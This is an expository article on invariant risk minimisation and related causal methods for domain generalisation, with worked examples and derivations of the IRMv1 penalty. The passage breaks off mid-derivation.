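# Invariant risk minimisation and related methods for domain generalisation, and their limits under distribution shift

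## What problem are invariance methods meant to solve?

Invariance methods train a machine learning model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on data from a source not used in training. They favour relations between input and label that hold in all of the training sources over relations whose strength varies between sources. Researchers call the wider problem domain generalisation, and had worked on it for years before the best-known invariance method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), appeared in 2019.

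The usual illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which describes a hypothetical neural network trained to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The training procedure didn't penalise this shortcut, since it works on the training photographs.

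Real classifiers fail in the same way as that hypothetical network. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a few photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For cows in a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels described the water and the shore but not the animal. A few hand-picked pictures prove little, so the main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest got 19% of new pictures wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at nine others, with the same species in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, but made the gap larger in relative terms. The scenery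 behind the animal therefore cannot explain the whole gap. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary from place to place.

Those models date from 2018. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds that CLIP, a newer model that matches images with text, is still vulnerable to associations such as zebras with grassland, although the background causes only a small fraction of its errors. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that larger models, which answer questions about images, may still rely on the background when the object itself is absent or unclear.

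### Environments, features and ordinary training

An environment, or domain, is a source or condition of data collection, such as a camera location, hospital, country or year. Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and the learner gets one dataset from each training environment.

A predictor $f$ usually has two parts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) writes this as $f = w \circ \phi$, where $\phi$ computes features from the raw input and $w$ turns those features into a prediction. The output of $\phi$ is the representation. In an image network, $\phi$ is typically everything up to the last layer, and $w$ is the last layer.

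A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration. It is spurious if it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pasture, and 90% in another's. Pasture predicts "cow" well in both countries, but not equally well, and this small difference is evidence that pasture is spurious. The animal's shape should predict "cow" equally well in both.

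The ordinary way to train a model makes no use of it. Write $\ell$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong one prediction is, and $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$ for the risk, the expected loss in environment $e$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all the training examples and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

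Minimising the average loss on pooled training data is sound if future examples come from the same distribution, because the average loss on a large sample is then a good estimate of future loss. That estimate may not hold for images of cows on beaches if the training images mostly show cows on grass.

### The worst case over environments

Arjovsky and colleagues put a different quantity in place of the average. They want a predictor with a low worst-case risk,

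$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution" and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment considered possible, including ones that nobody will ever observe. The learner has data only from a much smaller set of training environments. (Minimising the loss of the worst *training* group, as group distributionally robust optimisation does, is a different and easier task.)

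Whether this problem can be solved depends on which domains $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains. *Domain Adaptation and Generalization on Functional Medical Images* (2022), a survey of medical imaging, states the same minimum over predictors of a maximum over target domains, and allows the target to be any distribution. Taken literally, that version has no useful solution, because for every predictor some distribution puts all its weight on inputs where the predictor is wrong. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that, with no data from the test domain, one has to assume that the training and test domains share some statistical regularity, and that algorithms differ in which regularity they assume.

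*Invariant Risk Minimization* uses the theory of causation to define the set of environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. A structural equation model has one equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, for instance by holding a variable at a fixed value, and leaves the others alone. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and so a new environment. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of environments that interventions can produce, provided that the expected label given its direct causes stays the same and the noise in the label stays within bounds. The idea builds on *Causal inference using invariant prediction* by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), who observe that predictions from a causal model generally hold under interventions, while those from a non-causal model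 can be badly wrong.

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes this concrete:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, $X_1$ is a cause of the target $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives coefficients that depend on the environment. They are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$, or 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second.

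ERM nevertheless selects them. On equal amounts of data from the two environments, the pooled regression has coefficients 1/16 and 15/16 and a mean squared error of about 0.94. The regression on $X_1$ alone has an error of 15, sixteen times as much. If an intervention holds $X_2$ at one million, the pooled regression predicts about 937,500 whatever $Y$ is, while the error of the regression on $X_1$ stays at 15. Interventions can make $X_2$ arbitrarily large, so only the rule that ignores $X_2$ has a finite worst-case risk.

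The invariant rule is not always the better choice. If the three equations stay the same and only $\sigma^2$ varies, the pooled regression has the lower error for every $\sigma^2$ above roughly 0.88. The worst-case criterion protects against changes in how $X_2$ is generated, but someone who is confident that no such change will happen, and that the noise will remain large, loses a great deal of accuracy by choosing the invariant rule.

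### Three ways for data to change

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of labels given the input does not. For example, a camera trap moved to a darker valley takes more pictures at night, but a picture of a coyote is still labelled "coyote".

In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same classifier flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

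Label shift also changes the probability of the label given the input. Suppose that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 0.9% of those who cough have it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, 32% of those who cough have it. So a genuine symptom can fail to be an invariant feature if invariance means that the probability of the label given the feature stays the same.

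In correlation shift, the relation between a spurious feature and the label weakens or reverses, as in the story of the cows. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines it precisely as a case where a value of the feature occurs in both the training and the test data, but the probabilities of the labels given that value differ between the two. Its example is Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which colour goes with the label one way in training and the opposite way in the test. In diversity shift, the feature takes values that occur only in the training data or only in the test data. The cow on the beach could count as either, depending on how the background is described. A beach is new to the network, which makes this diversity shift, but beige is a familiar value that used to go with camels and now goes with a cow, which makes it correlation shift.

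The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also points out that covariate shift and label shift can hold at once when the input fully determines the label. This is nearly true of animal photographs. If the whole picture determines which animal it shows, the label given the whole picture is the same in every environment. The cow problem is then covariate shift with respect to the whole picture and correlation shift with respect to the background. This matters for the case against ERM because, when the model can represent a predictor that is right in every environment, ERM can in principle find it, as Arjovsky and colleagues concede, though it may need data from a great many environments. Invariance methods are intended to find it with data from only a few.

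### No data from the target

Domain generalisation is harder than the related problem of domain adaptation because the learner has no data from the target environment during training. In domain adaptation it has some, usually without labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish the two problems this way, as does a more recent survey, *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025).

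The pneumonia clinic shows how much unlabelled data can be worth. Suppose the August classifier catches half of all pneumonia cases and wrongly flags one healthy patient in 2,000. Under label shift both rates still hold in January. If the classifier now flags 5% of patients, the true share $q$ with pneumonia satisfies

$$0.5\,q + 0.0005\,(1 - q) = 0.05,$$

which gives $q \approx 10\%$, about twice the share that the classifier flags. The clinic can then reweight its August data to match, without a single January diagnosis. Lipton and colleagues do the same for any number of classes, using the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each label to members of each class. The calculation needs the January X-rays, though, and in domain generalisation they arrive only after training is over.

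Access to data from the target domain does not always help. Beery and colleagues tried a domain adaptation method on their camera-trap images and saw no improvement over the baseline. Often there is no target data to sample yet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz defend domain generalisation, the harder setting that uses no target data, as the closest approximation to real prediction problems, where unforeseen differences between training and test data are to be expected.

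### What shuffling throws away

Invariance methods require a record of which environment each example came from. Machine learning practitioners commonly shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets so that both follow the same distribution, but shuffling erases this information.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is an example. *Cold Case* (2019), a reconstruction of the dataset's history, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) originally released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a substantially harder test set written by 500 high school students. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) recounts that NIST collected the students' digits as a challenging test from a new population, and an early evaluation of 46 classifiers confirmed the difficulty.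 The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups. Their training set has 30,000 digits from each, and the test set also draws on both, with no writer in both sets. A score on MNIST therefore measures how well a classifier reads new writers from the same mixture, whereas the original split measured what happens when the population changes.

Arjovsky and colleagues object that data does not come shuffled in nature and that people shuffle it. A calculation with the cow example shows what information shuffling loses. Suppose two countries each have equal numbers of cows and camels. In the first, 80% of the cows are in pasture and 80% of the camels are in desert. In the second, both figures are 90%. A rule that uses only the background is then right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. Suppose also that a rule that uses only the animal's shape is right 80% of the time in both.

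When we pool and shuffle two collections of equal size, the background rule is right 85% of the time and the shape rule 80%. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the most accurate classifier on the pooled data follows the background rule whenever they disagree, and so ignores shape. In a third country, where only 10% of the cows stand in pasture and 10% of the camels in desert, that classifier is right 10% of the time.

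Keeping the two collections separate shows that shape predicts the label with 80% accuracy in both, while background is 80% accurate in one and 90% in the other. This variation is a reason to distrust the background, even though it is the better predictor overall. Splitting the shuffled data at random does not recover the variation, because background is about 85% accurate in both halves. Separate collections also do not help if background is equally predictive in each. For example, if 85% of cow photographs show pasture and 85% of camel photographs show desert in each of two countries, comparing the countries gives an invariance method no evidence that the background is spurious.

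## Why might a relation that is stable across environments hold in a new one?

A relation that has held in two countries or three hospitals may still fail to hold in the next one. The usual reason to expect it to hold comes from causal theory.

Suppose that rain raises the wheat yield only by moistening the soil, and that a large harvest lowers the price of grain. In ordinary years, rainfall, soil moisture and price all predict the yield. If farmers install irrigation, soil moisture no longer depends on rainfall, so rainfall stops predicting the yield. If the government fixes the price of grain, the price stops predicting it too. Neither change alters how soil moisture affects the yield, so the relation between moisture and yield holds in both cases.

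The same reasoning works in any structural equation model. An intervention on a variable other than the label $Y$ does not change the equation for $Y$. Given the values of its direct causes, $Y$ is therefore the same function of the same noise, and has the same distribution, in every environment that such interventions produce. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models and extend it to nonlinear ones. The intervention may act on the direct causes, as irrigation acts on soil moisture, but it must not act on $Y$. In general the list of direct causes must also be complete, because a change in an omitted cause can change the relation between $Y$ and the others.

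This argument derives invariance from causation. When the causes are unknown, a learner has to infer them from invariance, which is less reliable because a relation can be invariant without being causal. If all the environments are alike, for example, every relation is invariant, including the one between price and yield.

### Testing every set of variables

Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues propose, makes the reverse step with a statistical guarantee. For each subset $S$ of the input variables, it tests whether a single linear model fits every environment $e$:

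$$Y^e = X^e_S\,\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_S, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F \ \text{ for all } e$$

The coefficients $\gamma$ and the noise distribution $F$ must be the same in every environment. In the faster of the paper's two versions, the statistician fits one regression to the pooled data for each subset of variables and checks whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values, have the same mean and variance in each environment. The method then outputs the variables that appear in every accepted subset.

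In the wheat example, the data might come from one region with ordinary farming, one with irrigation and one with a fixed grain price. With enough data, the test rejects the empty set, because yields differ between the regions. It also rejects rainfall alone and every set that includes the price. It accepts the other two of the eight subsets, soil moisture alone and soil moisture with rainfall, because rainfall gets a coefficient of zero in the second. Soil moisture is the only variable in both accepted sets.

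The guarantee has a short proof. Let $S^*$ be the true set of direct causes and $\alpha$ the error rate of each test, say 5%. The test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever it does, the intersection cannot contain anything outside $S^*$. The output $\hat S$ therefore satisfies

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With $p$ variables there are $2^p$ tests, but they need no correction for multiple testing, because the method can include a false cause only if the test of $S^*$ gives the wrong result.

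The method can satisfy its guarantee without finding any causes. With a single environment it should return the empty set, and it often does so when interventions are weak or few. Peters and colleagues show that in a linear Gaussian model, all the direct causes can be identified with a separate experiment on each input that holds it at a value other than its usual mean. In some models one well-placed intervention is enough. In their simulations of 100 settings, the method kept false inclusions to about the intended 5%, while each rival's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise.

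### When the noise changes too

Equal residuals are a strong requirement. The three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues from the previous section does not meet it, even though the causal relation is the same in both environments. In that example, $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. The variance of $X_1$ and the variance of the noise in $Y$ both equal $s$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

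We can derive the regression weights by treating $X_1$ and $X_2$ as two noisy readings of $Y$. $X_1$ differs from $Y$ by noise of variance $s$, and $X_2$ by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each reading in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance, which gives $1/(s+1)$ for $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ for $X_2$. As $s$ grows, the cause $X_1$ becomes a noisier reading, so the regression puts more weight on the effect $X_2$. The four possible regressions are as follows.

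| Variables used | Weights at $s=10$ | Weights at $s=20$ | Residual variance at $s=10$ | Residual variance at $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has a non-zero weight that stays the same, but its residual variance doubles. With unlimited data, the test rejects all four sets, and invariant causal prediction identifies no causes. With limited data, it can do worse and identify the effect, $X_2$, as a cause. Given 1,000 examples per environment, the faster test easily detects the difference between 10 and 20 but will usually miss the differences of less than 5% in the last two rows. It then accepts $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, whose intersection is $\{X_2\}$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes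 that the noise in $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment.

The regressions that use $X_2$ are also the ones that fail when an intervention holds $X_2$ at one million, and this failure could not be predicted from their nearly equal residuals in training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the best weights agree across environments, and let the amount of noise vary. Their penalty, explained in the next section, measures departures from that condition.

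### Why the search does not work on images

The number of subsets doubles with each new variable. To apply their method to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues had to first select ten candidate causes for each target gene and then test sets of at most three, which left 176 sets per target. The 784 pixels of a handwritten digit in MNIST form about $10^{236}$ subsets. Limiting the sets to three pixels would reduce the number to about 80 million, but three pixels are too few to identify a digit.

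A cleverer search is unlikely to remove the problem in general. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider linear relations in just two environments, with all the variances and covariances known exactly. They prove that even then it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments, by translating 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into this question. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can answer every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

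Ordinary variable selection is also computationally hard in the worst case, but an approximation that is fast to compute, the $L_1$ penalty on the size of the coefficients, still gives good predictions under mild conditions. Gu and colleagues show that for invariant prediction, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in the worst case. Particular problems may still be easy, and their paper offers an efficient method for some that have extra structure.

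Images raise a more basic difficulty that faster computers would not solve. A cow may be on the left of one photograph and on the right of the next, so no fixed set of pixels corresponds to the cow. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the objects in the scene, not between pixels. A method for images must therefore compute features that correspond to those objects before it can test whether their relation to the label is invariant.

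### When the causal predictor is the safest

Suppose that a set of variables $S^*$ is invariant, meaning that the distribution of $Y$ given those variables is the same in all the training environments. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every test distribution in which this conditional distribution is still the same, subject to a technical condition. Everything else may change. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that the expected value of $Y$ given $X_{S^*}$ has the lowest worst-case squared error over $\mathcal{P}$.

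Any test distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ can be changed so that the other variables are noise unrelated to $Y$ and $X_{S^*}$, and the new distribution is also in $\mathcal{P}$. The invariant predictor's error doesn't change, since it ignores those variables. No other predictor can do better on the new distribution, because the other variables now contain no information about $Y$. So every other predictor's worst-case error over $\mathcal{P}$ is at least as large as the invariant predictor's.

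The invariant predictor can also do better on average than regression on the pooled data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a linear model in which one input is an effect of $Y$, and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. In this model, the invariant predictor has a smaller expected error in a new environment if the strength averages zero, or if it varies enough around a nonzero average.

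The theorem does not require $S^*$ to consist of causes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) argues that any algorithm with guarantees outside its training distribution must encode causal structure. The proof assumes that the label's own equation never changes, and it treats every invariant feature as causal. A small change to the example above shows that the second step is wrong. If the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in all environments and only the variance of $X_1$ changes, the best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1/11 and 10/11 everywhere. $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, but its relation to $Y$ given $X_1$ is invariant, and using it cuts the mean squared error from 10 to 0.91. Dropping $X_2$ because it isn't a cause would lose that improvement and protect only against a change that doesn't occur in these environments.

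### Trading safety against accuracy

Real shifts are seldom unlimited. In the cows and camels example, Gu and colleagues suppose that the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background because these rates differ. Ignoring the background is right if the next environment reverses the association, but the background would still help wherever it matches the animal more than half the time.

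Anchor regression gives the user a choice between these extremes. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from an "anchor" $A$, a variable from outside the system that records a source of variation, such as the environment of each example. Let $r = Y - X^\top b$ be the residual for coefficients $b$, and let $\bar r_A$ be the mean residual within an environment. With all variables centred, the method minimises

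$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r_A)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_A^{\,2}\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, which gives least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on making the mean error zero in every environment. If the environment affects $Y$ only through $X$, and enough environments differ in $X$, the solution approaches the causal coefficients as $\gamma$ grows. Computing the solution takes a single least-squares regression on rescaled data, with no search over subsets.

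Their main example has a hidden variable $H$ that affects both input and label:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

$A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1. Least squares gives 5/3 because a high $X$ suggests a high $H$, which helps predict $Y$. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ gives 9/7. Suppose that in a new environment $A$ no longer varies and an intervention shifts $X$ by a fixed amount $t$. The table below shows the mean squared errors, calculated from the equations.

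| Shift $t$ | Least squares | Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error for every shift, but least squares has lower error for any shift smaller than 2, and anchor regression has lower error than the causal coefficient up to a shift of about 3.5.

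Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in linear models. The anchor objective equals the largest squared error over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor produced in training, and up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large. In the example, $\gamma = 5$ gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts of up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means guessing how much larger future shifts will be than past ones, which can't be determined from the training data.

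The guarantee also covers only shifts like those in training. When the environment is the anchor, anchor regression detects only differences in means. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, every variable has mean zero in both environments, which differ only in variance. The term multiplied by $\gamma$ is therefore zero for every choice of coefficients, so anchor regression returns the pooled weights of 1/16 and 15/16 however large $\gamma$ is. The estimator of Gu and colleagues also moves between the pooled and the causal solution, but it penalises a variable more when predictions that use it vary more between environments.

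### When the label's own mechanism changes

All of this assumes that nothing changes how the label arises, but often something does. Hospitals revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and two teams of annotators may apply the same instructions differently. The winter rise in pneumonia at the clinic in the previous section was also a change in the label itself, and it changed how strongly a cough predicts the disease.

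In such cases the causal predictor may not be the cautious choice. If the shift in the example above acts on the hidden variable $H$ instead of $X$, the mean squared error is $5 + 4t^2$ for the causal coefficient and about $3.2 + 1.8t^2$ for least squares. Least squares is better for every $t$ because it uses the information $X$ carries about $H$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal coefficient, though known exactly, does worse than least squares at every size of shift they plot. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ does best there for medium and large shifts. Their theorem covers shifts in $Y$ or $H$, provided that the training environments differed in the same way, but the method may then no longer recover the causal coefficients.

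Peters and colleagues have a different reply for cases where the label's mechanism changed in only a few training environments. If at most two of ten hospitals changed their criteria, the statistician can accept a set of variables whenever it passes the test in some group of at least eight, without knowing which hospitals changed. Peters and colleagues also argue that the original method tends to fail safely, because a changed mechanism often leads the test to reject every set, and the method then yields no causal claim. However, the example with changing noise shows that a small sample can still produce a false claim.

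Neither reply helps if the mechanism changes for the first time in the new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the test environment is strong and that no training data can check it. They argue that domain generalisation is impossible without some such assumption, and that the usual one, covariate shift, is stronger. Covariate shift requires the label to keep the same relation to all the inputs together, while their assumption requires this only for some subset. This is a reasonable argument against pooling the data and assuming covariate shift, but it gives no reason to believe that the subset found in training will keep its relation to the label. Justifying that belief requires knowledge of how the labels arise, such as whether the next hospital uses the same diagnostic criteria.

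## What does invariant risk minimisation optimise?

IRM searches for an invariant representation $\phi$, whereas invariant causal prediction searches for an invariant set of input variables. The representation can be any function a neural network can compute, and IRM learns it by gradient descent instead of testing subsets of variables.

With $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ for the set of training environments, IRM chooses $\phi$ and $w$ to minimise

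$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \phi)$$

under the constraint that, for every training environment $e$ and every alternative classifier $v$,

$$R^e(w \circ \phi) \le R^e(v \circ \phi).$$

The sum is the training risk, which ERM minimises without any constraint. IRM's constraint requires the final classifier $w$ to be the best one on top of $\phi$ in each environment separately. If each of three hospitals kept $\phi$ and retrained only $w$ on its own patients, none would improve on the shared $w$. A predictor that meets this condition is an invariant predictor, and IRM picks the one with the lowest training risk.

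The constraint has a simpler equivalent if $w$ can be any function. For the squared loss, and for the logistic loss that is usual with two classes, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove that it holds exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[Y \mid \phi(X) = z] = \mathbb{E}_{e_2}[Y \mid \phi(X) = z]$$

for every pair of environments and every value $z$ that occurs in both. Under squared loss, the best prediction for inputs with $\phi(X) = z$ is their average label. An unrestricted $w$ can take any value at each $z$, so one $w$ is optimal everywhere if and only if the averages agree. Under logistic loss the best output is the log-odds of the label, which the average determines.

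In the first section's example, the background is right 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, and the animal's shape is right 80% of the time in both. If $\phi$ keeps only the background, a picture of a pasture shows a cow with probability 80% in the first country and 90% in the second, so the constraint fails. It also fails if $\phi$ keeps both features, because a cow-like shape in a pasture is a cow with probability 94% in the first country and 97% in the second. A $\phi$ that keeps only shape satisfies the constraint. A $\phi$ that discards everything also satisfies it, since half the animals are cows in both countries. IRM selects the $\phi$ that keeps shape because its training risk is lower.

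The condition requires the average label to match across environments, but not the amount of noise, and it doesn't restrict values of $\phi(X)$ that occur in only one environment. If the first country's photographs all carried a watermark, a $\phi$ that kept the whole picture would never take the same value in both countries, so it would satisfy the condition while keeping the background. Even without watermarks, hardly any two photographs are identical, so on a finite dataset an unrestricted $w$ could fit each picture separately. In practice, $w$ has to be simple for the constraint to exclude anything.

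### From a constraint to a penalty

The problem is bilevel, which means that it has other optimisation problems inside it. To check one candidate $\phi$, a program would have to find the best classifier for every environment, and it would have to do so again each time $\phi$ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \phi, e)$$

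$D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $D$ in the objective. *Invariant Risk Minimization* derives $D$ for a linear $w$ and squared loss, where the best classifier for environment $e$ has the closed form $w^e = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi Y]$.

The squared distance $\lVert w - w^e \rVert^2$ is the obvious choice for $D$, but it can grow without limit as the representation approaches the invariant one. In the three-variable example, $X_1$ is the cause of $Y$, $X_2$ is its effect, and $s$ is again the variance of both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$. The invariant choice is $c = 0$. For any other $c$, the best classifier has weights $1/(s+1)$ and $s/\big((s+1)c\big)$. The second weight grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, because it has to compensate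 for the shrinking of $X_2$. The table gives the penalty at $s = 10$, next to that of the alternative explained below it.

| $c$ | Squared distance between classifiers | Normal-equation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 10,000 |

The distance is zero at $c = 0$ but very large for non-zero $c$ near it, and it shrinks as the representation includes more of $X_2$. Gradient descent from any non-zero $c$ would therefore increase $c$ and move away from the solution.

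The alternative avoids the matrix inverse. A linear classifier is the least-squares solution exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\phi Y]$. Arjovsky and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the two sides:

$$D(w, \phi, e) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\phi Y] \big\rVert^2$$

In the example this equals $(cs)^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does.

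A model can still lower the penalty without changing its predictions. If it divides $\phi$ by 1,000 and multiplies $w$ by 1,000, the penalty falls by a factor of a million. Fixing $w$ and training only $\phi$ prevents this. It doesn't limit the predictions the model can learn, since $\phi$ can make any change that $w$ would have made.

The fixed $w$ can even be the scalar 1. If $w$ is the best linear classifier on $\phi$ in some environment, then multiplying the predictor $f = w \cdot \phi$ by a constant cannot lower the risk there, because the result is another linear classifier on $\phi$. Conversely, if no such multiplication lowers the risk in any environment, then $f$ is itself a one-output representation on which the multiplier 1 is optimal in every environment. So $\phi$ becomes the entire network, including its last layer, and the classifier is a constant 1 that multiplies the output.

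This step is exact for linear classifiers but not for the original constraint. Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor satisfying that constraint passes the multiplier test, but they also find predictors that pass the test without satisfying the constraint.

For squared loss, the difference between the two sides of the normal equations is half the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$. Other losses have a derivative too, so Arjovsky and colleagues use its square as the general penalty and call the result IRMv1:

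$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \phi) \right\rVert^2$$

A positive derivative means the outputs are too large for that environment, so shrinking them would lower the loss, and a negative derivative means they are too small. The penalty is zero when scaling the outputs up or down would not lower the loss in any environment. In a problem with several classes, the same multiplier applies to all the outputs. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit it approaches the constrained problem with a scalar classifier.

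*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) interprets this objective as a form of total variation, which measures how much a function changes, in this case the risk as $w$ varies. The paper proposes a version that uses the size of the gradient instead of its square and can handle a wider class of losses and representations.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

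Neural networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and squaring a derivative estimated from a mini-batch gives a biased result. If $\hat g$ is the estimate and $g$ the true derivative, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g^2] = g^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat g).$$

If the derivative has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, squaring its mean over a mini-batch of 100 adds 0.01 on average. With $\lambda$ at 90,000, that adds 900 to the objective. The added amount also depends on the model and is zero for a network that outputs zero for every input, so it pushes training towards a useless solution.

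Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by multiplying the derivatives from two independent mini-batches drawn from the same environment. The expected value of this product is the true penalty, $g^2$, although a single product can be negative.

```
f = the network; λ = the penalty weight
repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw independent mini-batches A and B from e
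        gA = d/dw [mean loss of w·f on A], at w = 1
        gB = d/dw [mean loss of w·f on B], at w = 1
        total = total + mean loss of f on A and B + λ·gA·gB
    take one gradient step on the parameters of f to lower total
```

The multiplier $w$ never changes and is there so that the program can differentiate with respect to it. The last line then differentiates that derivative with respect to the network's parameters, which automatic differentiation software can do.

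### What the penalty does in the three-variable example

For a linear predictor $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$, we can work out the gradient condition by hand. Write $a = v_1 + v_2$, $N$ for the noise in $Y$ and $M$ for the noise in $X_2$. Then

$$f = aX_1 + v_2N + v_2M, \qquad f - Y = (a-1)X_1 + (v_2-1)N + v_2M.$$

For squared loss, the derivative at $w = 1$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(f - Y)]$. $X_1$ and $N$ have variance $s$ and $M$ has variance 1, so the derivative is zero when

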